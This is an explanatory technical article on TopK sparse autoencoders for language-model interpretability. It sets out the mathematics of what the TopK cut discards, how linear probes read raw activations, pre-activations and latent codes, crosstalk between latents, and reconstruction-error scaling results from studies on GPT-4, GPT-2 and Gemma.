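# TopK activation in sparse autoencoders and the information it discards

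## How a TopK sparse autoencoder works and what a probe reads from it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to rewrite each internal state of another network, usually a language model, as a very long list of scores, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each non-zero score stands for one recognisable concept, such as French text or a mention of a dog. TopK, one of the rules that produce the zeros, keeps the k largest scores, often 32 or 64, and sets the others to zero. Researchers also feed these scores to classifiers that monitor a model's text for things like harassment. The zeros can affect these classifiers, because a concept that scored just below the cutoff is absent from their input.

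### Model activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector x of d numbers for each token. This vector is called the model activation, or raw activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, d is 768.

Single coordinates of x seldom mean anything on their own. Many researchers assume instead that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that x is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are *almost* at right angles, so a network can store more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks, including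 one trained to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues add that it is very unclear how much of the toy behaviour carries over to real networks.

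Superposition causes interference, in which a concept that is present makes its near neighbours look slightly present too. A readout with a threshold can filter much of this out. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example, with two features sharing one dimension. Every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A readout that also sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer.

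### Encoder, cut and decoder

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. It has n latents, with n much larger than d, and ideally each latent stands for one concept. (Shi and colleagues prefer the word "latent" to "feature" for exactly this reason: whether a latent matches anything the model itself uses is the thing one is trying to establish.) The encoder first computes a score for every latent:

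p = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc

These scores are the pre-activations. Each row of the matrix W_enc is a direction, and p_i measures how far x points along row i, once the encoder has subtracted the offset b_pre. Practically every entry of p is non-zero. Then comes the cut:

z = TopK(p), where z_i = p_i if p_i is among the k largest entries of p, and z_i = 0 otherwise

The entries of z are the latent activations. The number of non-zero entries, which the literature writes as L0, is k for every token. Finally the decoder builds an approximation of x from the survivors, and training minimises the squared distance between the two:

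x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

What remains, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error.

Papers differ on details. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which OpenAI adopted TopK, leaves out b_enc. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) keeps both offsets, sets any negative scores among the selected k to zero, and breaks ties by a fixed order of the latents, so that L0 is at most k. Gao and colleagues also zero negative scores in their code, but report that it makes no visible difference because the k largest scores are almost always positive. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) ranks scores by absolute size, and this matters more because a strongly negative score can push out a weakly positive one.

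The loss has no sparsity term because TopK already enforces sparsity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that no gradient passes back to the latents TopK excludes, so a latent that never reaches the top k never improves. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents went dead this way without countermeasures. They initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to model the reconstruction error. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4 activations.

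Ordinary training adjusts a latent only on tokens where it survives the TopK cut. On other tokens, its score before the cut is not directly trained to be sensible, so any meaning that score has is a by-product of training.

### A worked example

Take an SAE with six latents and k = 2, and a token with pre-activations

(4.0, 2.5, 0.9, 0.8, −0.3, −1.2).

TopK turns these into (4.0, 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0). A second token whose third score is 0.1 and whose other five scores are the same gets the same code. Suppose the third latent stands for threats, and the first token comes from a mild threat while the second does not. Any classifier that receives only the codes has to give both tokens the same answer, because the two inputs are identical.

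Whether dropping the 0.9 is a loss depends on where it came from. If the directions of the first and third latents have a cosine similarity of 0.2, then a strength of 4.0 on the first concept alone would give the third latent a score of 0.8, even with no threat in the text. TopK is meant to remove scores like this. In the example, however, each of the first two latents has the same score on both tokens, so interference from those two concepts cannot explain why the third latent scores 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on the other. Real pre-activations presumably mix weak concepts with interference, and the two can't be distinguished from the score alone.

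Whether a latent survives also depends on the other latents' scores. If the second latent had scored 0.5 on the first token instead of 2.5, the third latent would have survived with the same score of 0.9. A latent can therefore drop to zero because another latent's score rose, even if its own score didn't change. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), a study of latents that stop firing when someone rephrases a text, distinguishes this case from one in which a latent stays in the top k but outputs zero because its score is zero or less. The top scores are nearly always positive in practice, so the first case should be much more common.

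### Where TopK came from and why OpenAI adopted it

TopK was applied to images before it was applied to language models. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014; first posted as a preprint in 2013) used it on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and photographs of toys from the NORB dataset. The encoder was the transpose of the decoder, and selecting the k largest units was the only nonlinearity. The choice of k changed what the units learned. On MNIST with k = 100, they learned very local fragments that were too primitive for a simple classifier to combine. With k = 40, they learned longer strokes, which worked better for classification.

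In that paper, Makhzani and Frey trained with k active units but got slightly better classification results when they then kept αk units, with α > 1 chosen on validation data. The gain was small and the data were images, so this is weak evidence about language models, but the suspicion that a cutoff that works well for training may be too severe for classification has existed since the method was introduced.

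OpenAI's reasons in 2024 had to do with the rule that SAEs used before. Earlier SAEs applied ReLU, which only removes negative scores, and got sparsity from a penalty in the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all latent activations (the L1 penalty) and λ sets its weight. Training can lower this penalty by making every activation smaller, even when the set of active latents stays the same. This causes shrinkage, where activations are systematically too low for the strength of the concepts they represent. TopK removes this cause because it needs no L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues checked this by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents, then searching for the activation values that would reconstruct x best. These values were higher on average than the encoder's for ReLU SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs.

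The second attraction was that TopK lets a researcher set L0 directly by choosing k, instead of tuning the L1 penalty's λ and seeing what L0 results. This makes SAEs easier to compare. Gao and colleagues also reported better reconstruction than ReLU at equal sparsity, and said that TopK makes a latent's activations easier to interpret because it effectively clamps the small ones to zero. For a classifier, that same clamping causes the loss in the worked example. Gao and colleagues conceded a different drawback, that forcing exactly k latents on every token is "likely suboptimal", since some tokens presumably need more than others.

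### ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK

Three other rules come up repeatedly in the evidence. ReLU is the simplest:

z_i = max(0, p_i)

JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, gives each latent its own threshold θ_i, learned in training:

z_i = p_i if p_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

The motivation for a separate threshold is that a latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive even when its concept is absent, and ReLU keeps these false positives. Lowering the encoder's bias suppresses them but reduces the genuine activations by the same amount. A separate threshold sets low pre-activations to zero and leaves high ones unchanged. The number of active latents then varies from token to token.

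BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the TopK idea to a batch of B tokens at once:

z_i = p_i if p_i ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise, where τ is the (B × k)-th largest pre-activation in the whole batch

So k holds only on average, and a token with many strong scores can use more latents than a token with few. Because τ makes a token's code depend on the other texts in the batch, Bussmann and colleagues replace it after training with a fixed threshold. They estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest positive activation in each batch over a number of batches. At inference, a BatchTopK SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents.

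Applied to the two tokens of the worked example, the rules give:

| Rule | Code of the first token | Code of the second token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (4.0, 2.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0) | (4.0, 2.5, 0.1, 0.8, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | (4.0, 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (4.0, 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, all θ = 0.85 | (4.0, 2.5, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) | (4.0, 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, all θ = 1 | (4.0, 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (4.0, 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
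| BatchTopK, k = 2, both tokens as the batch | (4.0, 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (4.0, 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

ReLU preserves the difference but leaves four latents active per token. Whether JumpReLU preserves it depends on the threshold. BatchTopK loses it here, but adding a third token whose scores were all below 0.5 would free two places in the batch, and the 0.9 would fill one of them. The table makes the comparison look cleaner than it would be in practice because it holds the pre-activations fixed. Each rule shapes its own encoder during training, so the scores would also differ.

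### Probes and how they choose latents

A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a concept can be read from a vector. A researcher collects labelled texts, runs the language model on them, saves a vector for each text and trains the probe to predict the label. A linear probe, usually logistic regression, computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant and converts it into a probability. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 probing tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, including predicting whether a headline ran on the front page and whether a named athlete plays basketball. They used the vector at the last token of each text, where the model has already processed all the earlier tokens.

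The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC means the information is present and a simple classifier can extract it. As Shi and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether the language model *uses* the information, which requires an intervention to test.

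An SAE may have hundreds of thousands of latents, while a labelled dataset may have a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Researchers therefore often let the probe use only Q of the latents. A common way to pick them is the difference of class means. For each latent i, compute

s_i = |average of latent i over positive examples − average of latent i over negative examples|

then keep the Q latents with the largest s_i and train the logistic regression on those. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe this as one of several scoring rules for picking out single neurons, and use it as a first filter before more exact methods. Kantamneni and colleagues took it over for SAE latents, with Q = 16 for probes that a person can inspect and Q = 128 for performance.

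The cut can interfere with this selection as well as with the classifier. Suppose every positive example looks like the first token above and every negative example like the second. On pre-activations, the third latent gets s = 0.8 and all the others get 0, so the method selects the right latent. On latent activations, *every* s is 0, so the method has no basis for choosing. Real data are rarely this extreme. If the third latent passed the cut on one positive example in ten, with a value of 3.0, and never on a negative one, its s would be 0.3, which may well be enough to get it selected. The probe would then detect the concept in the strong cases and miss it in the nine in ten where the latent fell below the cut.

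### Three vectors to read

A probe can read the raw activation x, the pre-activations p or the latent activations z. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, an OpenAI study, tried all of them on a version of GPT-4o. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents and k = 64, so roughly one latent in 8,000 survives on any token, and they turned to pre-activations because they thought a k that small destroys some information. (When they read latent activations they swapped TopK for a JumpReLU with one shared threshold, set so that 64 latents were active on average.)

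Gao and colleagues scored their TopK SAEs partly by how well a probe on a single latent could solve 61 classification tasks. They gave the probe the latent's *pre-activation*, its value before TopK is applied. The scores therefore measure whether the SAE has learned a suitable direction, but not whether the concept can still be detected after TopK sets the smaller values to zero.

Although p contains more information than the TopK activations, reading it does not necessarily produce a better classifier. Its dense scores correlate with one another, partly through interference, which complicates any method that must pick out a few latents. *From Tokens to Policy* (2026), which selects SAE latents of images by repeated regression, compared p with the TopK activations at k = 20 and found that using p made the selection slightly less efficient for a given amount of data.

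The encoder computes p from x, and the cut computes z from p, so each step can lose information about the text but cannot add any. A gap between probes on p and z, with everything else equal, points to the cut. A gap between probes on x and z is harder to interpret, because the SAE may have no latent for the concept or Q may be too small, and TopK causes neither problem. The evidence needs to show whether the zeroed scores hold information about a concept that the k survivors lack, and how often this matters in practice. Where a probe on pre-activations does better, it would also help to know whether it has recovered something the SAE had isolated in a latent or has only found an indirect way of reading x.

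## What the mathematics says TopK removes

Anyone who knows an SAE's weights and one token's code z, but not the activation x behind it, can still work out a good deal about x. Each surviving latent supplies a linear equation. Write w_i for row i of W_enc, b_i for entry i of b_enc and S for the set of k survivors. Then for every latent i in S:

w_i · (x − b_pre) + b_i = z_i

The zeros supply much less. For a latent j outside S, it follows only that its score was no larger than the smallest survivor:

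w_j · (x − b_pre) + b_j ≤ smallest z_i in S

A TopK code gives one equation for each of the k latents it keeps and one inequality for each of the n − k it drops. Each independent equation reduces the dimension of the set of activations that could have produced the code by one. An inequality cuts off part of that set but, exact ties aside, doesn't change its dimension. So when the encoder rows for the k kept latents are linearly independent and all k kept values are positive, the activations that share a code fill a region of dimension d − k, where d is the dimension of the activation space. In GPT-2 small, d = 768, so with k = 32 the region has 736 dimensions.

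If either condition fails, the region has more dimensions. Two survivors whose rows are multiples of each other give the same equation twice. A negative survivor gives an inequality instead of an equation if the implementation sets negative survivors to zero.

A small example has d = 2, n = 3, k = 1, no offsets, and encoder rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The activation (2, t) has scores (2, t, −t), so its code is (2, 0, 0) for every t between −2 and 2. This code determines the first coordinate exactly but confines the second only to a segment, which has dimension d − k = 1. At t = 2.1 the code jumps to (0, 2.1, 0), which determines the second coordinate exactly but only limits the first to at most 2.1.

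*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes the general case. Each possible set of k surviving latents has its own cell in activation space, usually a convex polyhedron. Within a cell, the SAE is an affine map of rank k, so its reconstructions can vary in only k directions. The output jumps at the boundary between two cells, as it did at t = 2. The cells form a power diagram of order k, which is like a map divided according to which k towns are nearest, except that each town has a weight that can enlarge or shrink its territory.

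### Why counting dimensions overstates the loss

Losing 736 of an activation's 768 dimensions means losing less than 96% of the activation, partly because which latents survive also carries information. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with k = 1 and unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading its latents densely through the space. The equations would still leave d − 1 dimensions free, but the inequalities would confine x to a tiny region. They mention this as a warning, since such an SAE would be useless for interpretation. With a more typical 32,768 latents and k = 32, there are about 10^109 possible sets of survivors, and recording which one occurred can take up to 362 bits, not counting the latents' values.

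The other reason is that activations vary more in some directions than in others. Budd and colleagues derive the most accurate autoencoder that divides activation space into regions and applies an affine map of limited rank in each. For each region, it stores the average activation and the directions in which the data vary most, which amounts to a separate principal component analysis per region. Its error is the total variance in the remaining directions. Suppose that in one region 32 directions have variance 10 each and the other 736 have variance 0.1 each. Dropping the 736 loses 73.6 out of 393.6, or 19% of the variance.

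An SAE can't quite match this optimum because it uses the same decoder vectors in every region instead of fitting new directions to each. But sharing the vectors lets a latent keep the same meaning across regions. Budd and colleagues tried a TopK SAE on 100 points in three clusters on a plane. It had lower error than replacing each point with its cluster's average, but higher error than using the average plus one direction fitted to each cluster.

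Variance is also an imperfect guide to what a probe loses. A concept can be easy to read from a direction in which activations barely move, provided they move consistently. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, compares the two costs in a simplified problem where compression keeps a fixed number of directions and has no sparsity rule. If a direction has strength σ² in the data, dropping it adds σ² to the squared reconstruction error. Its cost to ridge regression, a linear readout with a penalty on large weights, is

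(σ² / (σ² + c))²

where c depends on the penalty. Take c = 1. Dropping a direction of strength 100 costs 100 in reconstruction and 0.98 in readability, while a direction of strength 4 costs 4 and 0.64. By the first measure the weaker direction matters 25 times less, and by the second about 1.5 times less. Both measures would drop the weaker direction first, but they disagree a lot about how much has gone.

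Deshpande also proves that two reconstructions with equal error and equal L0 can preserve different readouts. The proof uses two tokens with two coordinates. One reconstruction has error only in the second coordinate, and the other only in the first. The errors are the same size, but each reconstruction damages a readout that the other preserves.

Something similar happens in trained SAEs. On GPT-2 small, Deshpande added a loss term that penalises changes in what ridge regression can predict from the reconstruction. BatchTopK SAEs trained with this term at k = 32 distorted these predictions 10.6–11.4% less than SAEs trained without it, and their reconstruction was no worse. In a single pair of TopK SAEs, the term reduced the distortion by 11.5% and raised reconstruction error by 0.8%. Ordinary training therefore leaves out some readable information that an equally sparse SAE could keep. Probes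 limited to a few latents did not show the same gain in the one pair of SAEs Deshpande tested.

### Pre-activations and raw linear probes

Before the cut, nothing is missing so long as W_enc has rank d, which means that its rows together span the whole activation space. With n many times larger than d, an encoder would have to be quite degenerate to fail this. One can then recover x from the pre-activations exactly:

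x = b_pre + (W_encᵀ W_enc)⁻¹ W_encᵀ (p − b_enc)

In the three-latent case above, the scores (2, t, −t) plainly determine both coordinates.

Mathematicians call a set of rows with this property a frame. *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (Freeman and Haider, 2025) reviews the result that a ReLU layer gives different outputs for all different inputs exactly when, for every input, the rows that ReLU lets through still form a frame. The paper extends this result to a rule that keeps only scores above a fixed size. Fewer than d rows cannot span d dimensions, so when d = 768, an SAE with 32 or even 300 active latents fails the condition. Sparsity therefore causes some loss of this kind, whichever rule produces the zeros.

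The invertibility of p has a consequence for linear probes. Take any probe on the pre-activations, with weights a and constant c, and substitute the formula for p:

a · p + c = (W_encᵀ a) · x + c′

where c′ collects the constants. This is a linear probe on x. In the other direction, a raw probe with weights u has an exact equivalent on the pre-activations, with a = W_enc (W_encᵀ W_enc)⁻¹ u. The two give every token the same score, so they have the same AUROC. The pre-activation vector may have 32,768 entries where x has 768, but those extra entries don't give a linear probe a single new decision boundary. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the weights, the best probe on p and the best linear probe on x are the same classifier.

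Any difference an experiment finds between probes on x and probes on the pre-activations p has to come from the fitting, and regularisation is one source. Most probes have a penalty proportional to the sum of their squared weights, and the same boundary can have a different penalty in each set of coordinates. On x the penalty is proportional to ‖u‖². On p, the smallest penalty for an equivalent probe is proportional to uᵀ(W_encᵀ W_enc)⁻¹u. In the three-latent case this is u₁² + u₂²/2, so the penalty for reading the second coordinate is half what it would be on x, because two encoder rows lie along it. A trained encoder presumably has more rows along directions that proved useful for reconstruction, so a regularised probe on its pre-activations will favour those directions, which helps if the concept lies along them and hurts otherwise.

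Selecting latents changes the fit more drastically. A probe on Q pre-activations is a raw linear probe whose weight vector must be a combination of Q encoder rows. With 100 labelled examples and 768 free weights, a raw probe can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even by chance. A probe restricted to 16 rows usually can't, so it may well do better on new text if one of those rows points along the concept. Such a gain would come from what the SAE learned on unlabelled data, not from the TopK cut. When Q = 1, the setting Gao and colleagues used to score their SAEs, the probe is a raw linear probe whose direction must be that of a single encoder row.

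Selection also makes the choice of coordinates matter, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) illustrates with rotations of an autoencoder's code. A probe can undo a rotation exactly if it reads all the coordinates, but not if it is limited to a few.

Two coordinates are enough to illustrate the argument in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. Suppose the first is the label, +1 or −1, and the second is an unrelated +1 or −1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by √2. A probe on both new coordinates still recovers the label every time. Each new coordinate is zero on half the examples, so a probe on only one does no better than chance on that half and is right 75% of the time overall.

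The equivalence holds for a single token, and it still holds after averaging over the tokens of a text, because an average is linear. Max-pooling breaks it, because the largest value of a latent over a text is not a linear function of the largest values of the raw coordinates.

### How a cut can make a concept easier to read

TopK is not linear, so the equivalence ends at the cut. One limit still applies. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, computing z from x cannot add information about a label y:

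I(y; z) ≤ I(y; x)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A classifier that can use any function can therefore do no better on z than on x. Logistic regression is limited to a linear decision boundary, so it may do better on z if TopK performs a non-linear step that helps separate the classes.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* contains an example with one input dimension, three latents and k = 2. The scores are 1, x + 2 and −x + 2.

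| x | Pre-activations | TopK code |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | (1, 0, 4) | (1, 0, 4) |
| 0 | (1, 2, 2) | (0, 2, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 4, 0) | (1, 4, 0) |

Suppose the concept is "x is more than 1 away from zero". A linear probe on x can only rank inputs from low to high or from high to low, so its AUROC on these three values is 0.5. A linear probe on the pre-activations is no better, by the equivalence above. On the TopK code, the first latent alone classifies the concept perfectly, even though its pre-activation is 1 for every input. It becomes informative only because the other two latents' pre-activations both exceed 1 when x is near zero, so TopK sets the first latent to zero there.

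So no theorem implies that the sparse code must be worse for a linear probe, but how often trained SAEs benefit in this way is an empirical question. The same paper tested 15 concepts (ten image classes and five Yelp review ratings) using F1, a score that combines the share of a concept's examples found with the share of detections that are correct. For 12 of the 15, the best result across all the ReLU and TopK SAEs came from a single TopK latent. This is consistent with the idea that outranking can sharpen a latent, but the comparison covers only SAEs, with no probe on x.

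The paper also shows exactly how TopK changes the error of a latent that would otherwise fire whenever its score is positive. The error rises by the share of inputs where TopK removes a correct detection and falls by the share where it removes a false one. Suppose a concept covers 10% of tokens, and a latent scores above zero on tokens inside the concept that make up 9% of all tokens, and on tokens outside it that make up another 30%. Without TopK, its error is 1 + 30 = 31%. If other latents outrank it on 4 of those 9 percentage points and 28 of those 30, TopK lowers the error to 31 + 4 − 28 = 7%. But the latent now fires on only half of the concept's tokens, down from 90%. Someone monitoring for a rare and serious harm might reasonably prefer the version without TopK, despite its higher error.

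Even where a probe on z fails, z may still contain the information in the strict sense. The values TopK keeps are real numbers, so two tokens in a dataset rarely have exactly the same code, and a large enough lookup table could label every one of them correctly, though it would be useless on new text. A monitor needs information that a simple classifier can use after being fitted to a limited number of examples.

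The reconstruction x̂ is a linear function of the post-TopK code z plus a constant, so every linear probe on x̂ has an equivalent on z. Fitting probes to reconstructions can therefore underestimate how informative the code is but, apart from fitting effects, cannot overestimate it.

### Crosstalk

A pre-activation also contains contributions from concepts other than its own. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give the example of a sentence about a break-in, whose activation mixes "muddy footprint" with "broken window". If the features have directions v_j and strengths h_j, the encoder's score for latent i is

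p_i = Σ_j h_j (w_i · v_j) + constant

One term of the sum comes from the latent's own concept, and the others are crosstalk. Another feature with strength 20, whose direction has a dot product of 0.1 with w_i, adds 2 to the score even when the latent's own concept is absent. The latent's own concept adds the same amount when it is present at strength 2 and lines up perfectly with w_i.

Small overlaps also add up. Suppose 30 features of strength 5 are active in a space of 768 dimensions, and the encoder has 32,768 rows of length 1 that point in random directions. A typical dot product between a row and a feature direction is then about 0.036, and the combined crosstalk in a latent has a standard deviation of about 1. Roughly 700 latents would score above 2 from crosstalk alone. A weak concept of strength 2 would be among them, far outside the top 32. Trained encoders aren't random, and training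 discourages the most harmful overlaps, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't estimate its size.

Whether an overlap between two features is harmful depends on the data. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that the angle between the features is an incomplete measure of interference, because an overlap has no effect if the two never occur together and a large effect if they are often strongly active together. In an SAE whose encoder and decoder have separate weights, crosstalk also has a direction: latent A can leak into latent B's score without B leaking into A's. They find that some SAE designs keep overlaps between concepts that occur together, so that the concepts reinforce each other. For example, a latent for threats might get part of its score from anger. A probe on the threat latent's pre-activation could then succeed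 largely by detecting anger, which TopK may have kept through anger's own latent.

Costa and Tolooshams derive an identity for active latents by writing the activation as its reconstruction plus the reconstruction error. The same substitution works for a latent j that TopK has set to zero. With g_i for column i of W_dec:

p_j = Σ_{i in S} (w_j · g_i) z_i + w_j · (x − x̂) + b_j

The sum depends only on the survivors, and its coefficients are the same for every token, so a linear probe that reads all of z can already compute it. Only the second term contains information that the probe lacks, and it comes entirely from the reconstruction error. For example, a survivor with z_i = 20 and w_j · g_i = 0.1 contributes 2 to latent j's score. If the score is 2.9 and there is no offset or contribution from other survivors, the remaining 0.9 is what TopK removed.

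For a linear probe that reads the whole code, everything TopK removes is therefore in the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction were perfect, the zeroed pre-activations would add nothing. A probe limited to Q latents may lack the surviving latents it needs to compute the crosstalk, so a pre-activation can be useful to it even when z as a whole contains the same information.

### Competition between latents

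TopK in effect applies a threshold to each latent, as JumpReLU does, but the threshold is the k-th largest score among the *other* latents, so it changes from token to token depending on what else is in the text. This is why lowering one score in the six-latent example was enough to activate another latent. *A Geometric View* calls this relative activation, in contrast to the absolute activation of ReLU, which depends only on each latent's own score.

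For a classifier, this means misses may not be random. Suppose a mild threat gives its latent a score of 0.9. In a short, plain message, the cutoff might be 0.5, and TopK would keep the latent. In a passage dense with names, technical terms and quotations, the cutoff might be 3, and TopK would set the same latent to zero. A probe trained mostly on plain messages could not detect this, because a zero looks the same whether the concept was absent or other latents scored higher.

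Ranking does have an advantage when activations differ in overall size. With no offsets, doubling x doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged, so TopK picks the same latents. A fixed threshold would let more of them through. The threshold that Bussmann and colleagues give BatchTopK at inference has this drawback, but it makes a latent's survival independent of the other scores for the same token. (A fixed threshold also gives the same result before or after max-pooling, which TopK does not guarantee.)

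Measurements on the language model Gemma-2-2B suggest that latents that fail to fire on their concept have often been outranked by other latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examined latents that stand for a token's first letter, on tokens where such a latent stayed at zero while a more specific one fired, such as a latent for "st" instead of the one for "s". In TopK SAEs with k = 20, the letter latent's pre-activation was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent, so it was usually the ranking that set the letter latent to zero.

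The letter latents that TopK removed were seldom close to the cutoff. In the SAEs with k of 80 or more, the letter latent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so keeping a few dozen extra latents at inference would not have recovered most of them. Training with a larger k had a much bigger effect. In the TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and k of 20 to 40, a more specific latent replaced the letter latent on 22–32% of the tokens whose first letter a probe could identify. In every TopK SAE with k of at least 160, the figure was 2.4% or less. These percentages may not apply to concepts such as harassment, because first letters are unusually simple concepts and the positive scores may include some crosstalk.

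## Reconstruction experiments and how much of the activation vector is missing

A linear probe on the whole TopK code lacks only the information in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The size of this error is therefore a natural first measure of the loss, and computing it requires no labelled data. But the error can include parts of x that are missing for reasons other than TopK removing the latents that represent them. The surviving latents can have the wrong values, or the SAE may never have learned a latent for some part of x.

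### OpenAI's scaling law

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations, taken five sixths of the way through the network. They scaled every activation to length 1 and divided the squared error by that of a baseline that always predicts the average activation. An error of 1 therefore means that the SAE does no better than the average, and 0 means perfect reconstruction. For SAEs trained until the error stopped falling, they fitted this formula:

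L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. Only the first exponential contains n, so adding latents to the SAE reduces that part of the error but not the rest, which is a floor that depends on k alone.

| Latents (n) | k | Part that falls with n | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
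| 131,072 (2^17) | 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 131,072 (2^17) | 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 16.8 million (2^24) | 32 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 16.8 million (2^24) | 128 | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |

With 16.8 million latents and k = 32, the SAE's reconstruction error would be about 30% of the baseline error. Two thirds of that is the floor, which adding latents can't reduce. Keeping four times as many latents per token (k = 128) only lowers the error to 23% of the baseline. Doubling the total number of latents, n, removes 11% of the error above the floor at k = 32 and 14% at k = 128.

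The figures for 16.8 million latents are extrapolations, because Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of that size but lacked the compute to train it to convergence. The law also holds only while k is much smaller than d, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d. The error could be higher for larger language models, which needed more latents to reach the same error at a fixed k. It could also be higher for texts longer than the 64 tokens used in these experiments, since tokens later in a text were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because they carry more features.

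Gao and colleagues also measured how much the missing part matters to GPT-4. They replaced the activation with the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent SAE and let the rest of the network run as usual. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common scale, where 0% is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros and 100% is the loss of the intact model. Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with compute because replacing the activation with zeros does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores high on the common scale. A language model's loss improves only slowly with compute, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost nine tenths of its knowledge, but it does show that some of the reconstruction error affects GPT-4's predictions.

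### The floor

Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor on the error, since an SAE with enough latents can reconstruct anything, but they included one because the fit was substantially worse without it. They guess that some components of activations have much less structure than others, and that the least structured might be pure noise. To test how well SAEs reconstruct noise, they trained some with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors of 768 dimensions. The error fell with the number of latents, n, as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations, which have the same number of dimensions. Doubling the number of latents therefore removed less than 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on real activations.

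A sparse code captures noise poorly because the noise's variance is spread evenly over all directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that when the latents are perpendicular and k of D may be active, TopK can capture at most a share of order k ln D / D of such noise. This bound goes to zero as D grows and k stays fixed. For example, the 32 largest of 768 independent Gaussian coordinates, ranked by absolute size, hold about a quarter of the total squared length. Any concept that a model spreads this evenly over hundreds of directions would also be mostly missing from the code.

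Curvature is another possible cause. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted scaling laws to 844 public SAEs covering every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B. How fast extra latents reduced the error varied by layer, and the geometry of the activations predicted this rate better than depth did. They also tested 150 artificial datasets with controlled geometry. The dimension of the surface on which the data lay determined how fast the error fell, and the surface's curvature determined how much error remained at the largest SAE size. An SAE reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few fixed directions, which produces flat pieces that cannot exactly fit a curved surface. The 844 public SAEs use JumpReLU, so this kind of error floor is not specific to TopK.

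The floor's size is much less certain than its existence. When Gao and colleagues fitted error against training compute instead of against n and k, the curve levelled off at 0.09, about half the floor in the table. Zaher and colleagues studied too few SAE sizes at most layers to estimate a floor.

### Newer models

Measurements on later models often give lower errors. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents and k = 64 on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. It explained 85.8% of the variance, leaving 14.2% missing. This result isn't directly comparable with the GPT-4 figures because the model, layer and treatment of the activations all differ.

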